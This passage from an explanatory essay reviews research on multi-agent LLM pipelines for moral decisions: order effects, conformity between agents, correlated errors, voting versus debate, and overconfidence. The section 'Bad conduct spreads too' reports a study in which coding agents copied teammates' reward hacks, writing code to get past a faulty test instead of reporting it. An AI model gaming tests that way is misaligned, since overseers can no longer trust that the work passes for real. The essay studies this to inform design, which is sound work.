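| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

Suppose GPT would give some verdict 20% of the time. If another agent has just given that verdict in the same round, GPT's odds of giving it rise by a factor of 9.2, which brings the probability to about 70%. For Claude, the same 20% would rise to only 20.5%. In other versions of the statistical model, GPT's factor ranged from about 6 to 9, but the differences between the language models remained.

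GPT's inertia and its conformity are compatible. When models answer in parallel, GPT has already given a verdict before it reads the other one, and it keeps its own. In the first round of a sequential exchange, it has no earlier verdict to keep. Which model's verdict prevails can therefore depend on the protocol as much as on the arguments. With three models in sequence, GPT steered over 70% of posts toward blaming the other party when it went first and Claude went last, but that effect disappeared when Claude went second.

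The original prompts told the models not to switch to a wrong verdict just to agree. When a new version made consensus as important as correctness, all three models changed their verdicts more often in parallel debates. GPT showed the largest increase but was still the least flexible.

Chance accounts for some of the changes. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also had each model judge every post on its own, without a debate. GPT's first verdicts in the parallel debates matched its solo verdicts on 85–87% of posts, Claude's on 71–78% and Gemini's on only 53–54%. Part of Gemini's gap comes from the debate prompt, which made it much less likely to blame everyone. But a model whose answers vary when it is asked again may look persuaded when its verdict would have changed anyway. Having the model answer again without seeing the other verdict would show how much of the change was due to persuasion.

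These are older models without built-in reasoning, and each debate ran only once, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models. Even among older models, the order effect isn't universal. DeepSeek-V3.2, with its reasoning turned off, stuck to its verdicts about as firmly as GPT but had a within-round odds ratio of about 0.5, so it tended to move away from the verdict it had just read.

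### Four roles and 24 orders

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested order in a setup closer to the nurse's pipeline, because each stage had its own role, whereas the debaters all had the same task. Four roles (a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate) judged 5,760 synthetic credit applications, which covered every combination of a few values for attributes such as income, credit score and age. In the sequential version, each role saw the application and everything the earlier roles had written, then approved or denied the loan, and the last role's decision was final.

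Four roles can go in 24 orders. The applications, prompts and model stayed the same, so only the order changed.

| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% | 59 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% | 21.7 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | about 21 points |

These figures are from the paper's detailed results, but its main text gives narrower ranges for the two Llama models. Approval rates were lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did. With the smallest model, starting with the consumer advocate also led to many approvals, and starting with the regulator led to few. A risk manager who goes first doesn't make the final decision, so it must lower approval rates by influencing the roles after it.

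In the large models, the roles agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time, and later roles corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. In the small model, the roles agreed about 90% of the time, and later roles corrected 20% of errors. The approval rates for Llama 70B show that its later roles followed the earlier ones rather than reaching the same decisions independently. Between the orders with the highest and lowest approval rates, at least 21.7% of the applications, about 1,250, must have had opposite outcomes. Since the roles nearly always agreed within each order, the same roles must have approved an application in one order and denied it in another. The later stages in the large models fixed and introduced almost no errors, so three of the four calls were wasted.

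Both the verdicts and the wording of earlier roles affected the decision. When an earlier role used a hedged phrase such as "slightly elevated but acceptable", the risk manager often took it as a sign of hidden danger, and denials rose by 23% compared with neutral wording of the same data. In the nurse's case, a benefit stage might write, "It is probably safe to wait a day or two," and a later risk stage might respond only to the uncertainty. Prompting stages to admit uncertainty could therefore unintentionally make the verdict more cautious.

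Bajaj and colleagues also ran a parallel version, in which the four roles judged each application independently, so none could influence another, and a further model call, the judge, combined their decisions. With Llama 3B, the judge approved 98.3% of applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores. It treated different groups almost equally only because it approved nearly everyone. With Llama 70B, it approved 81.7%, ranging from 75% for low scores to 90% for high ones, so its decisions still depended on risk.

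Even a parallel design doesn't entirely remove order, because the judge has to read the four decisions in some sequence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was biased toward whichever option came last in Huang's moral dilemmas. Bajaj and colleagues ran the parallel version only once per model, so their results can't show whether reordering the decisions in the judge's prompt would have changed the outcome.

### Do larger models make it worse?

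Bajaj and colleagues claim that larger models strengthen these effects because they write more persuasive reasons and defer to one another more, but their own results mostly contradict this. The range across orders was far smaller for the large models than for the small one, and the small model was the judge that approved nearly everyone. Only the lack of correction was worse in larger models.

There is also too little evidence for a general claim about scale. The paper names four models but gives no results for Mistral 7B, which leaves one small model and two large ones, none of them recent. Qwen ran in only eight of the 24 orders, so its full range may be wider. The paper's title also says that safety does not depend on alignment, but the experiment did not compare better-aligned models with worse-aligned ones. The results do support the narrower claim that changing the order alone can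 change a great many decisions, even with a 70-billion-parameter model.

A much larger comparison suggests that more capable models follow the crowd less. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) had agents from 13 models pick four songs from a list of 48, read the lyrics and say which they would recommend. The songs were new, so no model could know which were popular. For each model, one group of agents chose independently, and 16 other groups saw how many recommendations each song already had. In eight of those 16 groups, the most recommended songs were also at the top of the list.

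In all 13 models, seeing the counts shifted recommendations away from those of the independent group. The shift was smaller in models that scored higher on a general capability index. The correlation was −0.85 when the list was in order of popularity and −0.55 when the order was random, though the second correlation just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Recommendations shifted two to three times as far in models without reasoning as in those with it, and GPT-5's shifted about as far as people's had in a similar experiment with music.

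Recommending a song resembles judging a contested Reddit post because neither has a clear right answer. But the agents saw only numbers, while stages in a pipeline also pass on reasons, which may be harder to resist. Following the numbers less also didn't mean recovering from a bad start. In the human experiment, later choices moved closer to people's independent preferences in 15 of 16 groups. When the most popular songs were at the top, the models' later choices moved closer about as often as they moved away.

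### Bad conduct spreads too

Agents can copy a teammate's methods as well as its conclusions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one faulty test always failed correct code. Vaid told the agents to report any task they couldn't complete and not to write code just to get past a test. Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labeled as accepted or rejected.

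When the record contained a cheat labeled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. Most of the 17 experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, though several other models also copied cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 of its trials with an accepted cheat in view.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. A warning from an honest teammate helped much more when the cheat was unlabeled (20% of agents still cheated) than when it was labeled as accepted (82%). An approval that comes before an objection may therefore be hard to undo.

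Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbors. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But agents cheated on only one of the two problems, and all 3,055 agents on the other followed the rule.

Telling agents who worked alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat, so part of the effect does not depend on teammates. An agent can also learn from a cheat in the record how to pass a test it would otherwise fail, but a moral pipeline has no such test. The evidence is therefore only suggestive for the nurse's case. If the risk stage invents a heart medicine and nothing marks this as a mistake, later stages may treat inventing details as acceptable.

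### Do models yield more to the right challenge?

Following an earlier stage would do little harm if models followed good verdicts more often than bad ones. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested this by adding a note to a question saying, without reasons, that experts or most people had chosen a particular answer. The harm rate is how often a right answer changed when the note was wrong, and the repair rate is how often a wrong answer changed when the note was right. The paper divides repair by harm, so a result above 1 means that the model yields more to good advice than to bad advice.

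On factual questions, nine models had an average repair rate of 40.2% and an average harm rate of 31.8%. The ratio of repair to harm, calculated for each model and then averaged, was 1.58. On 2,000 moral questions from ETHICS, the average rates were 36.8% and 37.1%, and the average ratio was 1.04. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models are "direction-blind" on moral questions and yield equally to right and wrong advice.

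A serious problem with this conclusion is that, before any note, the models matched the ETHICS labels only 50.3% of the time, about what guessing would achieve with two options. GPT-4o scored 48.6%, whereas the models in Thomas and colleagues' tests scored about 92% on ETHICS with a direct prompt. Even when at least seven of the nine models agreed, their answers matched the labels only about 51% of the time. Something may have gone wrong when Kim and Flanigan turned the items into two-option questions.

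If so, we can't learn anything about moral judgment from the ratio of 1.04. If a coin toss had decided each question's label, the "right" and "wrong" notes would differ only by chance, and any model would yield to both at about the same rate.

How often the models yielded doesn't depend on the labels, so that finding is more secure. GPT-4o changed 13–15% of its moral answers when the note was strongly worded, and GPT-4o mini changed 62–68%. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning first raised GPT-4o's rate to 31–34%. Telling the models to judge independently of outside opinion roughly halved the average rate, for both good and bad advice.

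A less direct kind of social pressure had little effect. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added to Reddit posts a line saying that everyone the narrator had talked to approved, 9.1% of verdicts changed, which is within the models' ordinary noise.

Other studies suggest that models yield more readily in some cases than in others. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) used questions with correct answers and compared unanimous peers with divided ones. Models switched from right to wrong answers when all their peers were wrong much more than they switched from wrong to right when all their peers were right, and asking for reasoning didn't reliably help. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that models judging images were generally more likely to give in when the image showed something morally right, though this pattern was less consistent on one of its two datasets. Whether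 current models yield more to good moral arguments than to bad ones is still an open question.

Equal yielding would have a simple consequence for a chain. Suppose an earlier stage is right in a share *p* of cases, and a later stage would be right in a share *c* if it judged alone. Whenever they disagree, the later stage gives way with probability *k*, whoever is right. Its accuracy is then

$$(1-k)\,c + k\,p$$

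This is a weighted average of the two accuracies, so it can't be higher than the better one. With *k* at 0.37, a later stage that is 80% accurate alone becomes 84% accurate after an earlier stage that is 90% accurate, and 73% accurate after one that is 60% accurate. If both stages are equally accurate, as they may well be when the same model runs both, the order affects which cases come out right but not how many. A chain can do better than its best stage only if later stages defer to earlier answers more often when those answers are right than when they are wrong.

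### Testing whether the order mattered

The three early stages in the nurse's pipeline can go in six orders. To test whether the order matters, one could run the case ten times in each order and compare the differences between orders with the variation among runs in the same order. The table gives two invented sets of results. Each stage goes first in two of the six orders, so each row covers 20 runs.

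| First stage | "Tell the daughter": order matters | "Tell the daughter": chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 18 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Benefit | 5 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Precedent | 7 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

In both columns, the pipeline returns "tell" in 30 of 60 runs. Someone who ran it once in a random order would have an even chance of either verdict and wouldn't know why they got the one they did. Randomizing the order removes a consistent bias across many cases, but it leaves each person's case to luck. If a loan application reaches the risk manager first, that applicant isn't helped by the next application going to the data scientist first.

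Running the stages in every order shows that they influence one another, but not what verdict each would give alone. To find that out, a researcher has to run each stage without the others' output. If the risk, benefit and precedent stages all give "tell" separately, their agreement when run in sequence is no sign of a cascade. If the benefit stage gives "keep the secret" alone but "tell" after the risk text is added, that text may have changed the verdict. Rerunning the benefit stage several times without the risk text would show how often its verdict changes by chance.

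GPT-4.1 rarely changed a verdict it had already written down, so asking for one at the start of a debate can affect the rest of the debate. Early verdicts should therefore be collected in separate calls and left out of the prompts for later stages.

This method can also reveal differences that a final answer alone would not show. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge Reddit posts independently and then reply to each post's writer. Models that had found the writer at fault often didn't say so in the reply. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) likewise collected eight models' judgments on moral dilemmas before changing how others disagreed with the models. Neither study needed a correct answer to measure how far the models moved, so the method is useful for cases that divide people.

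The benefit stage may have changed its verdict for the good reason that the daughter can't watch for symptoms she doesn't know about, which the risk text mentioned. To check, the researcher could pass on that sentence without the risk stage's verdict, and then the verdict without the sentence. If the verdict alone has the same effect as the sentence, the benefit stage is following the earlier verdict, and the designer should remove verdicts from the handoffs. If the result still depends on which stage goes first, the nurse should be told that the pipeline gave both answers.

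## Can separate roles cancel out each other's errors?

The roles in the loan experiment followed one another's verdicts, which stages can't do if they aren't shown those verdicts. A vote or an average can then remove many of the stages' mistakes, provided they make them on different cases. Copies of one model often make mistakes on the same cases, and combining their verdicts then changes little.

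### How much can a vote gain?

Suppose three judges answer the nurse's question and others like it. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three judges are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

The vote is therefore right 78.4% of the time. This is an example of the jury theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. With enough such judges, the majority is almost always right. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35% of the time, and adding more judges lowers that further. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) adds that the majority also becomes more confident in its wrong answers.

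When copies of a model vote, the independence of their errors matters as much as their accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time might have a 70% chance of being right on every case. If three copies of it judge independently, their majority vote will be right 78.4% of the time. But if the model is always right on 70 cases out of 100 and always wrong on the other 30, the copies will never disagree, and the vote will still be right only 70% of the time. If the copies share one answer in half the cases and judge independently in the rest, the vote will be right 74.2% of the time, which is half the gain from full independence.

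The same problem affects scores. Suppose *n* stages each rate the danger to the patient, their errors all have variance σ², and any two stages' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left[\frac{1}{n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\rho\right]$$

Averaging four stages with independent errors lowers the variance by 75%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85 of a single stage's, a drop of only 15%, and even a thousand stages would not lower it by more than 20%. Averaging reduces only random error, so if every stage rates the danger two points too high, the average will also be two points too high.

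Dividing 1 by the bracket gives the number of independent judges that would do as well, often called the effective number of votes. The table gives this number for some of the correlations researchers have measured.

| Source of the answers | Correlation of errors | Four answers are worth | Ten are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judges | 0 | 4 | 10 | none |
| Nine large models comparing sentences | 0.39 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
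| Different small models estimating quantities | 0.59 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| One small model estimating repeatedly | 0.91 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

### How alike are models' mistakes?

The figure of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, so the labels resemble those of many moral benchmarks.

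The nine-model vote was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli calculated that a vote among independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. The best single model scored 71.8% on this test and beat the vote by 2.5 and 6.5 points on two others. This comparison slightly understates the value of voting, because identifying the best model requires labeled cases. The average model scored 67.5%, so the vote was 4.5 points better than picking a model at random would be on average.

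Some sentence pairs are harder than others, which would make models fail on the same pairs even if they had nothing else in common. Kohli tried to account for this by grouping the pairs by how much people disagreed on them, and difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8% of the shortfall. But a pair can be hard for models without dividing people, so difficulty may explain more than that.

The two higher correlations come from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), in which small models made rough estimates of quantities. On another of its four datasets, the correlations were lower, at 0.73 within one model and 0.37 between models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

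None of these tasks involves moral judgment. Madur's five models agreed on about 90% of moral scenarios, but without right answers to check against, we can't tell how much of that agreement was shared error. The nurse's pipeline uses one model throughout, so the closest comparison is the error correlation within a single model. The pipeline's correlation may be lower because each stage has its own prompt.

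### Do different prompts or models help?

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) found that giving each voter a different strategy, such as working backwards or trying small cases first, did not help on competition mathematics. Reasoning first raised the average correlation in Kohli's panel from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Using models from different companies somewhat reduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided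 only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that neither changing the model family nor changing the prompt style removed the shared errors.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a less similar partner may be little use as a checker. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of false claims that both accept is

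$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%, so in this example making the models more accurate helps far more than making their errors less correlated.

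Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations with probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. The correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But both probes in a pair accepted the same false claim almost as often when the families differed (8.9%) as when they were the same (9.8%). With a second kind of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

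A panel can also contain the right answer and still vote for the wrong one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. The majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, because models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that no way of choosing among models' answers can help when all of them are wrong. In the nurse's case, if every stage assumes that the daughter would use the information kindly, voting won't reveal that she might not.

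### Does debate add anything to a vote?

In a debate, one agent that is right might persuade two that are wrong, which can't happen in a vote. In 2023, Du and colleagues reported that several copies of a model reasoned better and made fewer factual mistakes after reading one another's answers. But multi-agent debates usually end in a vote, and a vote alone can improve on a single answer.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the two effects. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven tests, including arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. The researchers compared a majority vote on the first answers with the result after two to five rounds of debate. In the debates, the copies saw all or some of each other's answers, or a central agent combined the answers. The table shows the debate format with the best average. It also gives the averages without arithmetic,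 because arithmetic affects them so much.

| Model and tests | One agent | Vote, no debate | Best debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all seven | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without arithmetic | 70.5% | 73.2% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all seven | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without arithmetic | 60.2% | 69.7% | 67.4% |

On average, the whole gain came from voting, and with Llama, debate then lost some of it. With Qwen, the loss came from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and this form of debate scored 76%. The test closest to a value judgment asked which of two replies people preferred. Debate did slightly better than voting on this test, but every method scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

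Choi and colleagues also gave the agents different personas. On school mathematics, personas such as a lawyer and an economist scored 93.7% when they voted, about the same as a vote without personas, and at most 89% when they debated. On medical questions, a doctor, a psychologist and other personas scored 82.4% when they voted and 84.2% when they debated, a difference of about five questions.

Their explanation is a theorem. They describe each agent's belief as a set of counts, one for every possible answer, and the agent adds one to a count whenever it sees another agent give that answer. This works like drawing balls from an urn. Suppose the urn holds seven balls marked "tell" and three marked "keep the secret". Someone draws a ball, puts it back and adds another with the same mark. The expected share of "tell" balls is then

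$$0.7 \times \frac{8}{11} + 0.3 \times \frac{7}{11} = 0.7$$

The share will rise or fall, but on average it stays the same. Mathematicians call this kind of process a martingale. If "tell" is the right answer, debate makes some agents surer of it and others less sure, and the two effects balance.

Debate can make a group less accurate even when it leaves each member's accuracy unchanged. Three independent judges who are each right 70% of the time reach 78.4% by majority vote. If they debate until they all agree, and each judge's accuracy stays at 70%, their shared answer is also right only 70% of the time. Voting no longer helps because their errors are no longer independent.

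The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Each agent must start with as much belief in the right answer as the agents it hears from have on average. Agents must also count answers without considering the reasons for them, so that a wrong answer has as much influence as a right one. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) objects that real agents also criticize what they read, and that debate helps if this criticism favors the truth. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) similarly argues that debate is no longer neutral if agents are more confident when they are right and others give confident answers more weight. According to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), an opposing theory proves that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions, including that good answers are already among those the agents read.

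Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, turn this disagreement into something one can count. Suppose a first vote is right on 70 cases out of 100. In 20 others a minority has the right answer, and in the last 10 nobody does. If debate rescues 30% of the outvoted answers, finds the right answer in 10% of the cases where nobody had it, and spoils 5% of the cases the vote got right, the gain is

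$$20 \times 0.3 + 10 \times 0.1 - 70 \times 0.05 = 3.5 \text{ cases}$$

If it spoils 10% of them instead, the gain is zero. As before, the gain depends on how many wrong answers are repaired and how many right ones are spoiled, here starting from the vote's answers.

In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues showed models another agent's reasoning with the stated answer removed. Correct reasoning moved the models toward the right answer more than wrong reasoning of the same length did, so these models were responding to the content of the reasoning and not just to how many agents agreed. However, the questions had checkable answers, and it is harder to test whether good moral reasons influence models more than bad ones.

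Their benchmarks included 60 moral questions. On these, Qwen3-4B scored 30% with a vote of 20 answers and 50% with debate. That 20-point gain made up more than three-quarters of its total gain over voting across eight tests. The model's most common answer to these questions was usually wrong, so voting could do little to help. OLMo-3-7B scored 25% with the vote and 23% with debate, about what guessing among four options would give. Two small models and 60 questions can't settle the matter, but these results suggest that debate may help more on moral questions than the average over all subjects implies, at least when the model has some grasp of the questions.

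### When did groups correct themselves?

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) looks more closely at what happens during a debate, using logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and a spy may do either. The agents, usually three, first assigned a role to every character. They then discussed the characters one at a time, each agent revised its answer, and a vote decided the outcome.

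In puzzles with four characters, the share of fully correct group answers rose from 17.3% before the debate to 69.3% after it. With eight characters, it rose from 3.3% to 36.0%. These gains are far larger than any in *Debate or Vote*, but debate may not explain all of them. The agents first answered for all the characters at once, then debated them one by one, with many more calls per agent. A single agent that worked through the characters in the same way might have achieved much of the gain.

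An agent that began in a correct majority almost always stayed there. When the majority was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with the right answer in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, but in one team Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6%. Groups rarely overturned a wrong majority, but these reversals contributed more to the final score than any other kind of change.

Groups did better when their first answers were more accurate, and when those answers had no clear majority. Mixing different models helped a little if some of them were strong. If all of them were weak, extra rounds or visible confidence scores made almost no difference. Strong models seem to correct a group by finding flaws in arguments, which they can check in a logic puzzle. In the nurse's case, the description could show that a lone stage was right about the heart medicine and the others were wrong, but it could not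 show who was right about whether the danger justifies breaking a confidence.

### When discussion moves every model the same way

Discussion can also change moral judgments without cancelling errors. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on moral dilemmas. Each model rated how acceptable an act was from 1 to 7, first alone and then after discussing the dilemma with one or two copies of itself. The groups were instructed to seek a consensus and had up to six rounds of discussion, after which each agent gave its rating privately.

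All six models became more accepting of harming one person to help others. The change was clear in "personal" dilemmas, such as pushing someone to his death to save five people, but not significant in "impersonal" ones, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves several. Pairs and groups of three did not differ significantly.

Across all the personal dilemmas, being in a group multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.8. If a model working alone had a 30% chance of giving a rating of 4 or more, it would have a 44% chance in a group. The table gives this factor for each model and the change in that model's agreement with statements that accept harming people for a greater good.

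| Model | Odds of a higher rating multiplied by | Acceptance of harm as a means |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | Rose |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.4 | No clear change |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.2 | Rose |
| QwQ | 2.0 | Rose |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.0 | Rose |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8 (significant only in groups of three) | Rose |

In one discussion, two agents considered a dilemma in which a parent must hand over one of two children for fatal experiments or lose both. The first agent rated handing one over at 2. The second praised the first's analysis, added a point about coercion and rated it 3. The ratings then rose to 4 and 5 and stayed there. Neither agent argued for a lower rating, so nothing offset the increase.

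Human groups also become more utilitarian, and the research that Keshmirian and colleagues cite attributes this to greater sensitivity to consequences. They looked for the same cause in models and found mixed results. GPT-4.1 groups became more willing to break a rule when the gain was large, while Llama groups also became more favorable to some choices with worse outcomes. Keshmirian and colleagues write that groups became more impartial between strangers and people close to them, but their figures for individual models mostly suggest the opposite. The evidence that groups accept more harm is clearer, though the reasons remain unsettled.

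The shift may not require other agents. The models working alone wrote one reply, while the groups exchanged arguments for several rounds. A single model that reconsidered the same dilemma repeatedly might have shifted too.

These dilemmas have no agreed answer, so the shift is not in itself an error. A utilitarian could say that discussion reduced the models' excessive caution about direct harm, which their safety training may have caused, while someone who thinks it wrong to use a person as a means could say that it weakened a sound objection. But both should agree that the errors did not cancel. If discussion had only averaged out random differences between the copies, the groups would have ended near the average of the solo ratings. Instead, all six models shifted in the same direction, so adding a discussion stage may push a pipeline's moral judgments in one direction as well as change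 their reliability. The nurse's dilemma involves no direct physical harm, so these results don't show which way discussion would shift judgments about it.

### How a panel can contradict itself

Voting has another problem, even if every judge reasons well. Suppose three judges agree that the nurse should tell the daughter only if both staying silent poses a serious risk and telling her would benefit the patient.

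| Judge | Is the risk serious? | Would telling benefit him? | Should she tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each row is consistent, but the majority says the risk is serious and telling would benefit him, and also that she should not tell. This is the discursive dilemma, or doctrinal paradox. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) describes how Christian List and Philip Pettit generalized it into an impossibility theorem. Roughly, no method can guarantee consistent results if it treats all judges alike and settles each question by the same rule, using only the answers to that question.

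A pipeline would have this problem if several copies voted on risk, several voted on benefit, and the synthesis stage received only the two results. Given "serious" and "beneficial", it would recommend telling, although two of the three judges who considered both questions would have said no. If the copies voted on the verdict instead, most would vote to keep the secret.

Neither method is always better. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time on each question, independently. The table shows how often three judges then reach the right verdict.

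| True answers | Right verdict | Vote on each question | Vote on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and beneficial | Tell | 61% | 49% |
| Only one of the two | Don't tell | 83% | 89% |
| Neither | Don't tell | 95% | 98% |

Voting on the verdict makes the panel less likely to break a confidence, because each judge has to answer yes to two questions before supporting disclosure. The choice of method therefore depends partly on whether wrongly breaking a confidence is worse than wrongly keeping one. A designer has to make that judgment, and may do so without noticing.

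Using scores doesn't avoid the problem, because *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) shows that averages and medians can also produce inconsistent group estimates. Suppose three judges put the chance of harm at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and its severity at 8, 5 and 2. Multiplying each judge's two numbers gives expected harms of 1.6, 2.5 and 1.6, which average 1.9. But the average chance is 0.5 and the average severity is 5, which multiply to 2.5. A pipeline with a cutoff at 2 would give different verdicts depending on whether it averaged before or after multiplying. Passing on each judge's complete set of answers would at least let the synthesis stage detect the conflict.

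### Opposed briefs are not independent estimates

The jury theorem is about judges who answer the same question. The risk and benefit stages are each prompted to argue one side, so if the first outputs "tell" and the second outputs "keep the secret", the disagreement may show only that each stage followed its prompt.

Briefs can still balance each other, because an error they share disappears when one score is subtracted from the other, although it would remain in an average. Suppose the true risk of silence is 5 and the true benefit is 4. If both stages score 3 points too high, the scores are 8 and 7, and risk is still ahead by 1. But if the risk score is 1 point too high and the benefit score is 3 points too high, the scores are 6 and 7, and the answer reverses.

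There is little reason to expect the two roles to exaggerate equally, and they didn't when Liu and colleagues had models take opposite sides of Reddit stories.

Briefs also can't correct a false fact that both sides accept. If the risk stage's brief contains a warning that stopping the heart medicine is dangerous, and the benefit stage's brief contains the reply that trust matters even with a heart medicine, the two disagree about the verdict but share the invented medicine. An opponent that has to check the other side's claims is more useful. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) gives a prompt for two debaters who defend opposite answers before a judge. Its instructions are to look for decisive errors on either side, accept valid points and support claims with verifiable quotations. In the nurse's case, neither debater would be able to find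 a quotation about a heart medicine.

A designer can test whether two briefs balance by giving both stages cases where the considerations on one side are trivial, such as a missed vitamin tablet or a secret the patient has already told everyone. If the synthesis stage still treats the two sides as nearly equal, it is giving the weaker brief too much weight. The designer can also have one stage argue for telling and the other for silence, then swap their assignments. If the verdict favors whichever side a particular stage argues, the bias comes from the pipeline's design, and adding more stages of the same kind won't remove it.

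## Does staging make the answer surer than it should be?

The synthesis stage in the nurse's pipeline might end with, "She should clearly tell the daughter. Confidence: 90%." The number may be too high, the word "clearly" may overstate the evidence, and a reader who sees separate paragraphs on risk, benefit and precedent may trust the verdict because the process looks thorough. These problems can occur separately. A model could put 60% beside a very assertive paragraph, and a reader might treat even a hesitant answer as settled because four stages led to it.

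### How the number can go wrong

Suppose the verdict depends on four findings: stopping the medicine is dangerous, the patient won't restart it by himself, his daughter could help, and nothing short of telling her would work. Each finding is 90% likely. If they are independent, the probability that all four are true is

$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

A synthesis stage that receives "90%" in every handoff may still output 90%.

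Multiplying the probabilities of the four findings assumes they are independent, as it did with the accuracies of stages. The chance that all four are true could be as low as 60%, if no two are ever false in the same case, and is at most 90%, if they are always false together. None of these figures is exactly the probability that the nurse should tell the daughter, because there might be another good reason to tell her.

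Doubts can also disappear before the last call. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system that compares two facts after a web search. Its final answer sounds confident, and a later checker receives none of the earlier uncertainty that should have prompted a closer look. Similarly, the nurse's risk stage might consider several possible medicines but pass on only the sentence about a heart medicine.

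Agreement between stages can also raise confidence too far. Suppose three stages all favor telling, each is right 70% of the time, and both verdicts were equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent, the probability that they are right is 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³), or 93%. If the second and third stages just repeat the first, the probability stays at 70%. In the loan experiment, the large models' roles nearly always agreed, so four approvals were hardly better evidence than one.

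In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had teams of ten copies of the same model debate hard mathematics and science questions. After three rounds, agreement within the teams was as high as 90.1%, but the teams were no more accurate than copies that revised their own answers without seeing anyone else's. They sometimes voted down a right answer that some of the copies had given. The models were small (7 to 8 billion parameters) and had no assigned roles, so a pipeline of stronger models might do better.

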